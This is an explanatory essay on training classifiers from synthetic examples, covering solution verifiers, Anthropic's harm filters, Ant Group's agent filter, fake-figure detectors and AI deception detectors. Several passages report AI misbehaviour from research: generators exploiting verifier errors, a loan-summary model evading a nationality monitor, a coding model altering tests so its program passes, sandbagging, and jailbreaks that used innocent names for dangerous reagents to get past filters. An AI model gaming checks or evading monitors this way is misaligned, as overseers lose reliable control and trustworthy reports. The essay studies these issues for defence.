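# Training a classifier on examples made to be accepted: how the procedure is gamed and how to guard against it

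## The procedure and the terms needed to judge it

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort items into categories. Many classifiers have only two outputs, accept and reject. A spam filter accepts a message by delivering it to the inbox, and a marking program accepts an answer by scoring it as correct. The target property is the property that acceptance should certify, such as the message being harmless or the answer being right.

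A classifier needs many examples of both kinds to learn from, and for several important tasks nobody has them. Developers then make their own, often with a language model or an image generator. This is cheap and sometimes the only option, but an example can pass a check without having the property the check is meant to certify, and the classifier still learns from it.

### Four steps, four classifiers

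The developer first states the target property. A generator (a person, a model or a program) then makes items that should have the property and items that should lack it, and each item gets a label. The developer trains the classifier on the labelled items, then tests it on items it was not trained on and counts the mistakes.

*Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) is a straightforward example. The target property was a correct solution to a mathematics or programming problem. Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, wrote several attempts at each problem so that the set would contain both right and wrong ones. The developers removed problems that an automatic check could not mark reliably, such as proofs and ambiguous questions. For mathematics, this left 3,634 examples, each pairing a question with two attempts, drawn from 628 different questions. The developers held out 294 examples for validation.

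That classifier is a solution verifier, meant to accept correct solutions. Verifiers are now often used in reinforcement learning, where a language model earns a reward for each answer the verifier accepts. The model in training therefore gains from every false accept, an item that passes although it lacks the target property. Whether an item is a false accept depends on how the developer stated that property. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of such verifiers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that if the property is valid reasoning and not just a right final answer, then a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false accept.

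A harm filter accepts harmless requests to a language model, as the filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) do for Anthropic's Claude. A user who wants help with a weapon, for example, hopes for a false accept. An honesty detector examines a model's words or internal activations and accepts statements that the model believes. A model that picked up a hidden objective in training and lies to conceal it would benefit from a false accept. A detector of AI-made images accepts genuine ones, so people who fabricate figures for scientific papers or forge images for political purposes want their fakes to pass. Goodfellow (2019) observes in *A Research Agenda* that the forger needs only one fake to get through, and that the detector's approval makes this fake more credible than it would be without a detector.

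Real examples of the items to reject are hard to get in all four cases, for different reasons. Some are rare. Some are secret, because authors who slip generated figures into a paper do not disclose them. Others are dangerous to collect, because a library of working answers to harmful requests could itself do harm. Some do not exist yet. In *Did you lie?*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) state that researchers have no real examples of the case they may care about most, a highly capable model with goals its developers did not intend. Researchers have to produce lies by prompting or training models to lie.

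### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier judges 1,000 items, of which 950 have the target property and 50 lack it. The figures are invented.

| | Accepts | Rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the target property | 931 | 19 | 950 |
| Lacks the target property | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 936 | 64 | 1,000 |

The classifier makes 5 false accepts and 19 false rejects (items that have the property but are refused). Recall, the share of bad items it catches, is 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity, the share of good items it accepts, is 931 of 950, or 98%. Precision, the share of its rejections that are right, is 45 of 64, or about 70%. The base rate, the share of items in real use that should be rejected, is 5%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 97.6%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that accepted every item would reach 95% without catching any bad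 ones.

Papers in different fields disagree about which verdict to call positive. In research on verifiers, a pass is the positive result, so a "false positive" is a false accept. In research on spam, spam is the positive class, so a false accept is called a "false negative". The meanings of recall and precision also depend on which class is called positive.

Recall and specificity do not change merely because bad items become rarer or more common. Precision does. With b for the base rate,

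precision = b × recall ÷ [b × recall + (1 − b) × (1 − specificity)].

If half of the 1,000 items were bad, the same classifier would reject 450 of them rightly and 10 good items wrongly, a precision of 98%. If only one item in 1,000 were bad, it would reject about 21 items per thousand, and its precision would be about 4%. Developers can make as many bad items as they like, so the test sets they make can be far more balanced than real traffic. Precision on such a set is then almost useless for predicting precision on real traffic.

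In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson worked through an example of this. A hypothetical small computer installation logs a million records a day, including about ten from each of two break-ins, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that catches every break-in can raise a false alarm on no more than about 1 in 100,000 innocent records. If it does so on 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real. Axelsson concludes that the false alarm rate limits how useful a detector of rare events can be.

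Most classifiers produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which an item is rejected. A stricter threshold catches more bad items but also rejects more good ones, so a recall figure means little without the false-reject rate at the same threshold. Small errors in setting the threshold also matter. One well-known lie detector had a reported recall of at least 96% while flagging 1% of honest statements. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold, and measured a recall of 73.2% after correcting it.

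A checker can also make one kind of error much more often than the other. In results that Gupta and Joshi compile for a standard set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and refused 10.4% of right ones, while a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and refused 16.2% of right ones. Which checker is better depends on who submits the answers.

### What a test from the same generator measures

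Developers commonly make one large set of examples, train the classifier on part of it and test on the rest. The classifier has not seen the test examples, but they come from the same generator as the training examples. In *Calibrated Reasoning*, for example, Qwen3-8B generated both the training examples and the 294 validation examples.

Generators tend to produce recurring patterns. An image model may favour certain textures, and a language model asked for wrong solutions may keep making the same few mistakes. A tell is a feature that goes with the label but is not the target property, and a shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a tell. Because the tell appears in both the training and test items, a shortcut can score as well as a rule that tracks the property. A high score on such a test therefore shows that the classifier's labels match this generator's labels on this generator's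 output, but not whether the classifier can recognise the target property elsewhere.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SciFigDetect*, measured how large the gap can be. They collected 72,965 real figures from scientific papers and made 150,807 synthetic ones with two image generators, Nano Banana Pro and GPT-image-1.5. To remove obvious tells, they converted all images to one file format, matched their sizes and trimmed the blank margins that the GPT model leaves. They then trained nine detectors. Those trained on Nano Banana fakes caught an average of 83.3% of new Nano Banana fakes but 48.7% of GPT fakes. Those trained on GPT fakes caught 87.5% of new GPT fakes but 26.1% of Nano Banana fakes. One detector, Effort, would look nearly finished on an ordinary test. After training on Nano Banana fakes, it passed 99.72% of real figures and caught 97.57% of that generator's fakes, but it caught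 only 28.40% of the GPT fakes.

Training on both generators helped a good deal, with Effort then averaging 95.58% across real figures and the two kinds of fake. Hu and colleagues rightly warn that this result still covers only generators the detector has seen, and a third could bring the gap back.

Taking test images from a different source does not guarantee a fair test. *Brought a Gun to a Knife Fight* (2025) reports that a simple detector built on a recent general-purpose vision model beat specialised detectors by more than 20% in accuracy on fakes found in the wild. Its performance fell sharply on images the model could not have seen, which were private photographs and synthetic images from after its training cutoff. The authors suspect, but do not claim to have proved, that the vision model had seen similar material in its original training. They conclude that test data must be independent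 of everything a model has learned from, including the data used in that original training.

The same circularity can hide false rejects. *VerifierBench* (2026) examined checking programs written by a language model that rejected valid solutions. Eight of them passed their self-tests because those tests contained only solutions that the faulty check accepted. The researchers picked these cases to explain known failures, so the cases show how the fault stays hidden but not how common it is.

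### How an item passes without the property

Some items carry a label by construction, meaning that the label comes from how the item was made and not from a check. A solution is labelled "correct" because the generator was told to write a correct one, or a statement is labelled "honest" because the prompt asked for honesty. Even where there is a check, the item may have been built to satisfy it. The original tests for MBPP, a collection of short programming exercises, let through 15.30% of a model's programs that a longer set of tests rejects, according to figures in Gupta and Joshi (on inspection, only about half of such programs turned out to be wrong). A verifier that learns from the original tests treats the wrong programs as examples of correct code. The central failure of the procedure is that the label "accept" comes to mean "built to pass", and the classifier learns what passing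 items look like.

It can happen without ill will or pressure on anyone, just because the generator is narrow. Cooney and colleagues compared lies that models told under instruction with lies from 13 models that the researchers had trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. They scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, where random guessing scores 0.5. For three detectors that do not read the model's written reasoning, the median fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on trained ones. A fourth, which does read the reasoning, still scored 0.82 on trained lies, but this is partly an artefact because the researchers had used the same reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested lie detectors on types of lie absent from training and found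 that access to more of a model's internals did not always improve detection.

A narrow generator can also make items whose labels are wrong from the start. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all at Google DeepMind, discuss a benchmark prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it wrote the denial as a scene from a novel, describing posture and a steady gaze. The benchmark's rules count this answer as dishonest, but the researchers doubt that the model treated the exercise as anything but fiction. A detector trained on enough such answers might learn to detect fiction instead of deception.

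The problem gets worse when the generator is rewarded for being accepted. *Can machines reason non-verbally?* (2026) describes a verifier and a generator that train together. Expert solutions are labelled 1 and the generator's solutions 0, and each update pushes the generator towards higher scores from the verifier. The label depends only on the source, so a generated solution gets 0 even if it is correct. The generator can score highly either by being correct or by exploiting a systematic mistake of the verifier, and the two can't be told apart from the score alone. (Prover-verifier games, which set a writer of solutions against a checker, are an attempt to make this pressure useful.) Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors, which a model cannot learn to bring about, from errors that occur whenever some phrase or format appears, which it can. A test on a fixed set of answers may completely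 miss how exploitable a verifier is. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that in mathematics, verifiers that are themselves language models were more accurate than rule-based ones on fixed test sets but easier to exploit during training.

The idea that items change in response to the classifier is older than language models. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes it as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Adversary gains when a malicious item passes but incurs a penalty for each feature it changes, so it looks for the disguise with the smallest total penalty and uses it if that penalty is less than the gain. Classifier therefore estimates both how likely a malicious item is to look like the incoming one and how likely it is that some other malicious item would have the incoming one as its lowest-penalty disguise. In a test on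 a mailing list with 481 spam messages, an ordinary filter missed 94. Once Adversary could add up to 20 words to a message, the filter missed all 481. A filter that accounted for the disguises missed 93. This result depends on generous assumptions, especially that each side knows the other's penalties and that Classifier knows how Adversary will play. Over further rounds, the players' strategies never settled, because words that helped spam through in one round became suspicious in the next, fell out of use, and so became useful again.

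Dalvi and colleagues also assumed that Adversary had not tampered with the training set, as a saboteur does. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes evasion, which means disguising items so that an existing classifier accepts them, from poisoning, which means placing examples in a training set to change what the classifier learns. A saboteur doesn't need access to the classifier, only to some source from which its developers take examples. When a narrow generator produces a tell, it does so by accident, and a tester who looks at enough of the output has a fair chance of noticing it. But a saboteur can choose a tell that appears in no item the tester is likely to try.

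## Generating the examples and checking their labels

What a classifier learns from manufactured examples depends on which examples the developer makes and whether they are labeled correctly. Anthropic's harm filters for Claude are a good case to study because the company has described them in two papers a year apart, and the first reports that some batches of data made the filter worse.

### From written rules to a working filter

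The researchers began by writing a constitution, their name for a list of rules about what users may and may not get from the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* prints one for chemical weapons. That constitution forbids help with acquiring, making and deploying the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly, and with evading the checks on buying them. The longer list of permitted topics includes ordinary chemistry, such as how batteries work, and everyday requests, such as a workout plan. It also includes making a fake ID and planning an assassination, because Anthropic wanted this filter to recognise only chemical-weapons information. A request for help with a bank robbery is acceptable for the same reason. This target is much narrower than harmlessness in the ordinary sense, so labelling the examples correctly requires reading the rules.

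A helpful-only model then wrote queries for the categories in the rules, along with both harmful and harmless answers to each query. Developers train such a model to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests, so it will write forbidden examples that an ordinary chatbot would refuse to write. It still refuses sometimes, so the researchers used a language model to find and remove the refusals. A refusal labeled "harmful" would train the filter to block answers that Claude ought to give.

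The researchers made more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, varying the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and applying known jailbreaks (prompting techniques that get a model past its safeguards), sometimes in combination. For the prototype filter, they rewrote both permitted and forbidden examples. If they had rewritten only the forbidden ones, the rewriting itself would have become a sign of forbidden content, and the filter might have refused anything in an unusual language. Adding more kinds of rewriting and more training data generally made the filter more robust.

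The researchers also trained the prototype on attacks invented by a model. They gave a helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreaks and had it outline a long conversation, then fill in the outline. At first they counted an attack as successful if a grading model judged that the target had not refused and had produced something harmful. Many of these attacks did not get an answer to the forbidden question they started from, and training on them made the filter refuse too many harmless requests. The researchers then kept only attacks whose answers overlapped enough with a helpful-only model's answer to the plain question. For balance, they added about as many harmless questions on dangerous topics, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together, the attacks and these questions generally made up less than 2% of the training examples.

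Finally, the researchers added a pool of ordinary harmless requests to keep the filter from refusing too much. External contractors supplied these requests, and Anthropic took none from customers' conversations. If people write only acceptable requests while models write all the forbidden ones, the filter can learn to treat human phrasing as a sign that a request is acceptable.

Anthropic trained two classifiers on this material, one to check the user's request and one to check the answer as the model produces it. The second can cut an answer off partway, so it has to score unfinished answers, but each training label describes a whole one. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards 50%, although nothing in it is harmful.

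The successor paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, has a neat remedy. It applies to a probe, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations. At each token (a word or piece of a word) the probe produces a score, which the researchers average over a window of 16 tokens. Call this average z_t. The error at token t then counts towards training with the weight

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) ÷ Σ_s exp(z_s / τ),

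where the sum runs over the tokens of the conversation and τ is 1. A token with a low score gets almost no weight. The probe can therefore score the shared opening as harmless at almost no penalty, even when the label for the whole conversation is "harmful". A high score in the middle of a harmless answer gets a large weight and a large penalty, which suits a filter in which one false alarm blocks the rest of the answer.

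The successor also differs in that its classifiers read the request and the answer together as one item. Testers had got past the first design by having the model use innocent names for dangerous substances, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents. Such an answer reads as harmless, and a labeller who saw only the answer would have to guess its label. The researchers still trained the newer classifiers on synthetic data made in the same way as before.

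The two papers give these refusal rates:

| Filter | What Anthropic measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype (2025) | Share of Claude.ai traffic refused | about 44% |
| Improved version with the prototype's rules (2025) | Share of Claude.ai traffic refused | about 1.74% |
| Chemical-weapons version (2025) | Extra refusals in 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 percentage points |
| Rebuilt version of the 2025 design (2026) | Share of production traffic refused | 0.073% |
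| Final system (2026) | Share of production traffic refused | 0.050% |

Anthropic lengthened the list of permitted topics, reset the thresholds and added more kinds of rewriting in the same new version, so it is unclear how much of the fall from 44% to 1.74% came from better examples.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports an 87% drop in refusals from the original system, but this compares two different measures. It gives the new refusal rate as 0.05% on harmless queries. The original figure was an increase of 0.38 percentage points over an unguarded model, about 19 conversations in 5,000, for a filter with different rules. Compared with Anthropic's own rebuild of the older design, refusals fell by about a third. The 0.05% also counts every query the filter refused, including any it was right to refuse, so wrongful refusals were at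 most 0.05% of traffic.

### Choosing what to generate

A developer can use one generator or many. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from the Chinese technology company Ant Group, describes a filter that protects AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as running code or managing files. The team used 74 openly available language models as generators. It listed 160 variants of risky request and gave every variant to every model, for up to 11,840 prompts. For a second round, it chose at most one risky example per model and variant and asked the models for new versions. It kept about 1,000 of the new versions per variant, balanced so that no single model dominated. After translation into 132 other languages and several rounds of filtering, the team had 935,405 requests, of which 508,675 carried no risk.

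Using many generators makes any one model's habits a small part of the data. The fake-figure detectors that Hu and colleagues trained did much better with two generators than with one. But a single generator costs less, and a person can read enough of its output to learn its typical faults. For dangerous material, a developer may also have only one suitable model. The 74 models are also less diverse than 74 unrelated models would be, because they all worked from the same instructions and some belong to the same families. Balancing would not remove a habit they all share. Having each generator write both acceptable and unacceptable items probably matters more than the number of generators. If one model wrote all the acceptable items and another wrote the rest, a classifier could simply learn to recognise which model wrote each item.

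Another choice is whether to make examples separately or in pairs. Ant Group's generators wrote each risky request together with a harmless one that shared its surface features. A pair might consist of an instruction to wipe a company's backups and an instruction to check that nobody can wipe them. If the examples were written separately, the word "backups" might appear mostly in risky requests, and the classifier could learn to treat it as a sign of risk. Pairing puts the word in both requests, so it doesn't help predict the label. The team removed near-duplicates from the risky and harmless sets separately, so that neither member of a pair would be deleted for resembling the other.

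A drawback of pairs is that the harmless example is close to the line by design, so it is more likely to be mislabeled than a request for a cake recipe. Developers face the same trade-off whenever they decide how hard the acceptable examples should be.

Easy examples take little work to make, and their labels are nearly always right. They also help a filter catch attacks. Adding the examples from Anthropic's list of permitted topics to the general pool of harmless requests improved its chemical-weapons filter's robustness to attacks by over 40%. This is probably because a filter that gives harmless requests high scores can avoid refusing them only with a lenient threshold, which lets attacks through. Removing any one of the three groups on the list (harmless chemistry, harmless requests on other subjects, and harmful requests on other subjects) made the filter worse.

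Easy examples can still leave a classifier poorly trained on cases near the boundary between permitted and forbidden content. The chemical-weapons filter wrongly rejected 1.50% of chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Of 1,000 chemistry conversations from real chatbot users, Claude refused 3.6% without the filter, and the filter blocked another 3.4%. The researchers attribute the errors to the filter's limited grasp of technical material, and larger classifiers generally made fewer of them. The training examples may also have contributed. Most of the permitted chemistry on the list is everyday, industrial or school-level, so the filter had few clear examples of advanced chemistry that it should accept.

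The obvious remedy is to generate borderline acceptable examples, but Anthropic's experience with them is mixed. For the chemical-weapons filter, the researchers left out all the data from automated attacks because early experiments showed that its "benign" questions were too similar to the forbidden categories and made the labels noisy. They advised other developers to keep such questions away from the line between acceptable and forbidden. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* named targeted examples of where that line lies as a possible improvement. The two positions are compatible, because a classifier learns the most from borderline examples if their labels are right, but a model can write these examples far more easily than it can label them. They are worth generating if the developer can pay to have the labels checked.

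As a compromise, Ant Group limited how many paired examples it used. It trained the part of its filter that detects prompt injection (instructions meant to hijack an agent) and jailbreaks on 106,265 attacks and three kinds of acceptable examples: 88,400 harmless requests from the pairs, 99,724 requests that were risky in some other way, and 115,197 ordinary harmless requests. It capped the paired examples at the number of attacks, and all the acceptable examples together at three times that number.

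### What a label by construction can settle

A label by construction is only as reliable as the link between how the developer made an item and the property being labeled. For synthetic images the link is very close, because authenticity depends on where an image came from, and a developer who generates an image knows it is fake. Labels of "genuine" are less reliable, because a collection of figures from scientific papers may include some that the authors fabricated.

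For mathematics the link is weaker, but someone can often check the answer another way. For harm filters the label depends on judgement, and Anthropic found that its graders sometimes failed to tell general information from specific instructions that would really help someone do harm. Honesty is the hardest case. An instruction to lie may produce a false statement, but a detector is supposed to recognise what the model believed and intended, which no transcript records directly.

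Smith and colleagues examine this last difficulty for strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. They describe three ways an example that looks like strategic deception may be something else.

Behaviour that looks deceptive may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead fools predators without knowing what they think, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. One disputed case is a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal what it was doing, or it may only have picked up a habit of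 harsher wording. Smith and colleagues expect the second, because the task was so narrow, but say that finding out would take further work. An experimenter could test this by changing what the model has reason to believe about its audience and seeing whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

The model may also be playing a part, as Gemini seemed to be when it answered the secret-service prompt with a scene from a novel. The researchers asked several Google models whether prompts from that benchmark looked like ones they would meet in real use. Most of the models found most types of benchmark prompt much less plausible than prompts from real applications, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. The researchers acknowledge that the question itself may have made the models suspicious. Another of their examples, from an early version of a different test,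 doesn't depend on asking the model about the prompt. The user asked a multiple-choice question and claimed that the right answer would help to build a bioweapon. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, often gave a wrong letter, which the test would count as deception, and then told the user that it had done so on purpose. A model trying to fool the user would not have revealed this, unless it was unable to hide it.

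Finally, the prompt may have changed the model's belief. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its standing instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company. It then identified itself as Qwen, and only strong contrary evidence or something close to a jailbreak made it stop. They think the model was honestly reporting a belief the prompt had given it, but a labeller who knows the model is Gemini would record a lie. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen had a different effect. With the benchmark's fictional prompts, the model almost always called itself Gemini again when invited to stop role-playing.

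These cases are all hard because a language model's beliefs are difficult to infer from its behaviour. People work out what an animal believes by watching what it does and assuming that it wants food or safety. An observer is unsure of a language model's goals as well as its beliefs, and many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. In a plain conversation, the model's only actions are its words, so nobody can compare what it says with what it does.

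### Five ways round the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and judge them valuable but insufficient on their own. A developer could ignore intent and look only for statements that the model believes are false. These are easier to produce than strategic deception, and a detector for them would also catch strategic lies. The researchers call this potentially promising, but the developer would still have to establish what the model believes and decide whether a line spoken in a role-play counts as a falsehood.

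Labels could instead come from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model writes there that it plans to deceive, the label is rarely in doubt, and the researchers consider this method sound for current models. But the method labels deception as honest when the model doesn't write it down, so a detector that only recognised written scheming would get a perfect score. Future models may be able to plan without writing, or write in a form that monitors cannot read.

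A third approach is to train a model to hold a known false belief, for example by training it on invented documents that treat the belief as fact, and then train it to lie about the subject. Someone must still verify that the model has adopted the belief, since other researchers have found that it sometimes has not, especially when the belief is implausible. Verification is harder if the model has also learned to hide the belief when asked. Smith and colleagues see some promise in beliefs that affect a model's behaviour as well as its statements. For instance, if a model believes that the user is a woman, its answers to unrelated questions may change. Cooney and colleagues used such beliefs in some of the models they trained to lie. Even when the behaviour changes, though, the model might be acting out a role rather than holding the belief.

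Developers could also study deception as it occurs in ordinary use, particularly in agents, whose actions can contradict their statements. The researchers expect fewer conceptual problems here but more competing explanations for each incident, and they think current models may not deceive strategically there. They still consider the behaviour worth detecting for its own sake. For example, a coding model that alters the tests so its program passes is a problem whether or not it has beliefs about its users.

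The last option is to train a detector on simple cases and hope that it generalises to strategic ones. This is the strongest reply to the argument, since many successes in machine learning have come from such generalisation. For example, researchers can steer a model's behaviour reasonably well with an adjustment derived from a single pair of prompts. Smith and colleagues don't rule this option out, but they answer that without trustworthy examples of strategic deception, nobody could tell whether the detector had generalised. A company would want that evidence before it responded to a detector's alarm with a drastic step such as pausing deployment.

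Their answer is persuasive, but it concerns testing and gives no reason to stop training on simple cases. It does suggest focusing labelling effort on a small set of well-understood hard cases for testing, which would be more useful than thousands of additional prompted lies. The existing evidence casts doubt on the hope. Smith and colleagues expect reflex-like deception to depend on many separate mechanisms inside a model, which would leave a detector little to generalise from. In the tests by Cooney and colleagues, three detectors that had done well on prompted lies did much worse on trained ones. That result is not decisive, because some of the same doubts about belief and role-play apply to the trained lies.

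### A label audit

Labels for harm filters and solution verifiers are easier to check, because a competent person who has the rules can usually decide whether a label is right. Checking every example may be impractical, but checking a random sample gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong. Suppose a developer has 10,000 examples that a generator made to be acceptable. The developer draws 200 at random, and a checker finds that 16 lack the target property. (All the audit figures here are invented.) The estimated error rate is 8%, or about 800 bad examples in the full set.

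A different sample of 200 would have given a somewhat different figure. One standard formula for the range of plausible error rates, the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where p is the error rate in the sample, n is the number of examples checked, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.08 and n = 200, the interval runs from about 5.0% to 12.6%. The full set therefore plausibly contains between 500 and 1,260 examples that teach the classifier to accept something it should reject.

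Checking four times as many examples only halves the width of the interval. If the developer checked 800 examples and found 64 bad ones, the estimate would still be 8%, and the interval would be 6.3% to 10.1%. Even if none of the 200 had been bad, the upper limit from the same formula would be 1.9%, or about 190 bad examples.

The checker should also record what kind of example each error is. Suppose that 40 of the 200 were borderline cases and that 12 of the 16 errors were among them. The error rate would then be 30% for borderline examples and 2.5% for the rest. The 30% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 40 examples, but even the lower end of its confidence interval (about 18% to 45%) is far above 2.5%. In the full set, about 600 of the 800 bad examples would be among some 2,000 borderline ones, so the developer could recheck those 2,000 instead of all 10,000. Concentrated errors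 also do more damage, because hundreds of wrong labels on similar items consistently train the classifier to accept items of that kind, while scattered errors mostly make it less certain.

The formula assumes that the 200 examples are independent, but they may not be if some are rewrites of the same original. Ant Group's pipeline translated every English example into Chinese and one other language, so a mislabelled original could appear three times. An auditor should sample from the originals and check separately whether the rewriting changed the meaning. Ant Group used a model to relabel each translation and discarded those whose label had changed.

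Examples made to be unacceptable need a separate audit. Errors in them, such as Anthropic's stray refusals and failed attacks, lead the classifier to reject acceptable examples.

### Who should do the checking

The interval accounts for chance in drawing the sample but not for the checker's mistakes. A larger sample would narrow the interval without correcting those mistakes. The generator is a poor choice of checker because, if it misunderstood the rules when it wrote the examples, it will probably misunderstand them in the same way when it checks them. If it recognised only 4 of the 16 bad examples in the sample, the audit would give an error rate of 2%, with an interval of 0.8% to 5.0%. The 8% that a competent checker found lies outside that interval.

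The classifier in training is also a flawed checker, because it has learned from the labels under review and will tend to agree with them, including the wrong ones. If the developer deletes every example on which the classifier disagrees with the label, they will also delete some correct examples that could have fixed the classifier's mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* trained its probe on graded scores from a much larger classifier instead of the yes-or-no labels from the synthetic data, and found that performance was similar. This is a sensible way to train a small classifier. But the scores would be a poor check on the labels if the larger classifier had learned from the same synthetic data, because it could then have learned the same errors.

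*SingGuard-NSFA* separates generating examples from labelling them more than Anthropic's papers do. After a generator wrote an example meant to be risky or harmless, a different model, Qwen3.5-122B, labelled it afresh, and the team discarded the example if the new label differed from the intended one. A larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, then labelled the remaining examples, and the team again discarded any with conflicting labels. In the test sets, each label needed votes from at least four of seven models.

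The training and test labels are not fully separate. The two Qwen models that checked the training labels were also on the panel of seven that labelled the test sets, along with a third Qwen model, and Ant Group built the filter on Qwen3.5. If Qwen models make the same mistakes about what counts as risky, those mistakes could affect the training labels, the test labels and the filter. The overlap matters for the reported results. All four versions of the filter had F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) of at least 94% on the team's own test sets. The largest version scored 91.29% on requests adapted from five public benchmarks. The team describes these requests as fully independent of the training data, but the same panel labelled them.

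A person who knows the subject is a better choice for an audit of 200 examples. The checker should have the written rules but should not see the intended label, because seeing it would encourage agreement. Sets of a million examples still require automated checkers, but these have weaknesses that people can exploit. In Anthropic's human trials, the most successful participants mainly took advantage of the automated grader. Discarding every example on which models disagree makes the labels cleaner, but it also makes the training set easier, because those examples are likely to include many of the borderline ones. Developers who filter this way should set the disputed examples aside and have a person label at least a sample of them.

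## Testing whether the classifier has learned the generator's habits

A classifier can ignore the target property even after a developer has corrected every wrong label, so a label audit cannot reveal the problem. If a tell predicts the label as well as the property does, the classifier tends to use whichever is easier to detect. Once it relies on the tell, it classifies nearly every example correctly, and few errors remain to push it towards anything else.

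Suppose a company wants a classifier that accepts correct answers to customers' questions. Model A writes all the correct answers for the training set, and people write all the wrong ones. On new answers from the same two sources, the classifier is 99% accurate. It may have learned to recognise mistakes, or it may have learned to recognise model A's prose. To find out, the company also needs wrong answers from model A and correct ones from people. The table shows what would happen on 250 answers of each kind. (The figures are invented.)

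| | Accuracy if the classifier detects only the author | Accuracy if it detects correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, by model A | 99% | 99% |
| Wrong, by model A | 1% | 99% |
| Correct, by people | 1% | 99% |
| Wrong, by people | 99% | 99% |
| All 1,000 answers | 50% | 99% |

Many real classifiers would fall somewhere in between. If a classifier judges a share q of the answers by their author and the rest by their correctness, and makes no other mistakes, its accuracy is 1 − q/2 on the whole set but 1 − q on the two kinds of answer that were missing from training. With q at 40%, those figures are 80% and 60%. The company should look at the four rows separately, because overall accuracy falls by only half as much as accuracy on the two missing kinds.

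This test works only for a tell the developer has already thought of. Other checks can help find tells the developer hasn't thought of, and the easiest needs no new examples.

### Training on part of each item

The developer hides whatever a judge would need to decide whether an item has the target property, then trains a classifier on the rest. For a solution verifier, this could mean showing the solution without the question. If the classifier still does much better than guessing, the visible part probably contains a cue that reveals the label.

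The best-known case comes from language inference, where a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. To build a large collection called SNLI, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked for one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. It was right about 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. On MultiNLI, a later collection, it was right 53% of the time.

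The workers often wrote false sentences by using a negative word such as "nobody", and true ones by replacing something specific in the caption with a more general word. Leading models given both sentences did much worse on the items that the one-sentence classifier got wrong, which suggests that their high scores also depended partly on these habits.

A classifier can score well on part of an item for legitimate reasons. A request that mentions nerve agents is more likely to be harmful than one that mentions cake, and a harm filter should use that information. A score near chance is also limited evidence, because it applies only to the part the classifier was given, and a more capable classifier might have found a pattern there.

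### Naming the generator

Another check is to train a second classifier to say which generator made each item. The developer should run it on items that share a label, so that differences between acceptable and unacceptable items cannot help. It will often succeed, but how much this matters depends on how unevenly the labels are spread across generators. If generator g made a share w_g of the items, and a share p_g of those are acceptable, a classifier that knew only the generator could reach an accuracy of

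Σ w_g × max(p_g, 1 − p_g),

where the sum runs over all the generators. With two generators that each made half the items, one 90% acceptable and the other 10%, this comes to 90%. If half of each generator's items were acceptable, it would be 50%, and knowing the generator would be useless. A developer can do this sum before training anything.

Research on whether language models can recognise tests offers a similar check on deception datasets. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built a probe for Llama 3.3 70B from short exchanges in which the model is asked whether it is being tested and answers yes or no. They then used the probe to sort prompts by whether they look like tests or real use.

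The researchers measured the probe by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen test prompt a more test-like score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The probe scored 0.816. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and a probe usually reads the activations at one of them. The researchers picked the best of the model's 80 layers using the same data, so the score is somewhat inflated. Classifiers that used only a prompt's length or its number of special characters scored 0.584 and 0.598, so the probe was detecting more than these two features.

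Nguyen and colleagues applied the probe to four datasets for studying deception. The probe classified 37% of the prompts in AI Liar as test-like, 81% in Roleplaying, 94% in Sandbagging (where a model deliberately underperforms) and 100% in Insider Trading.

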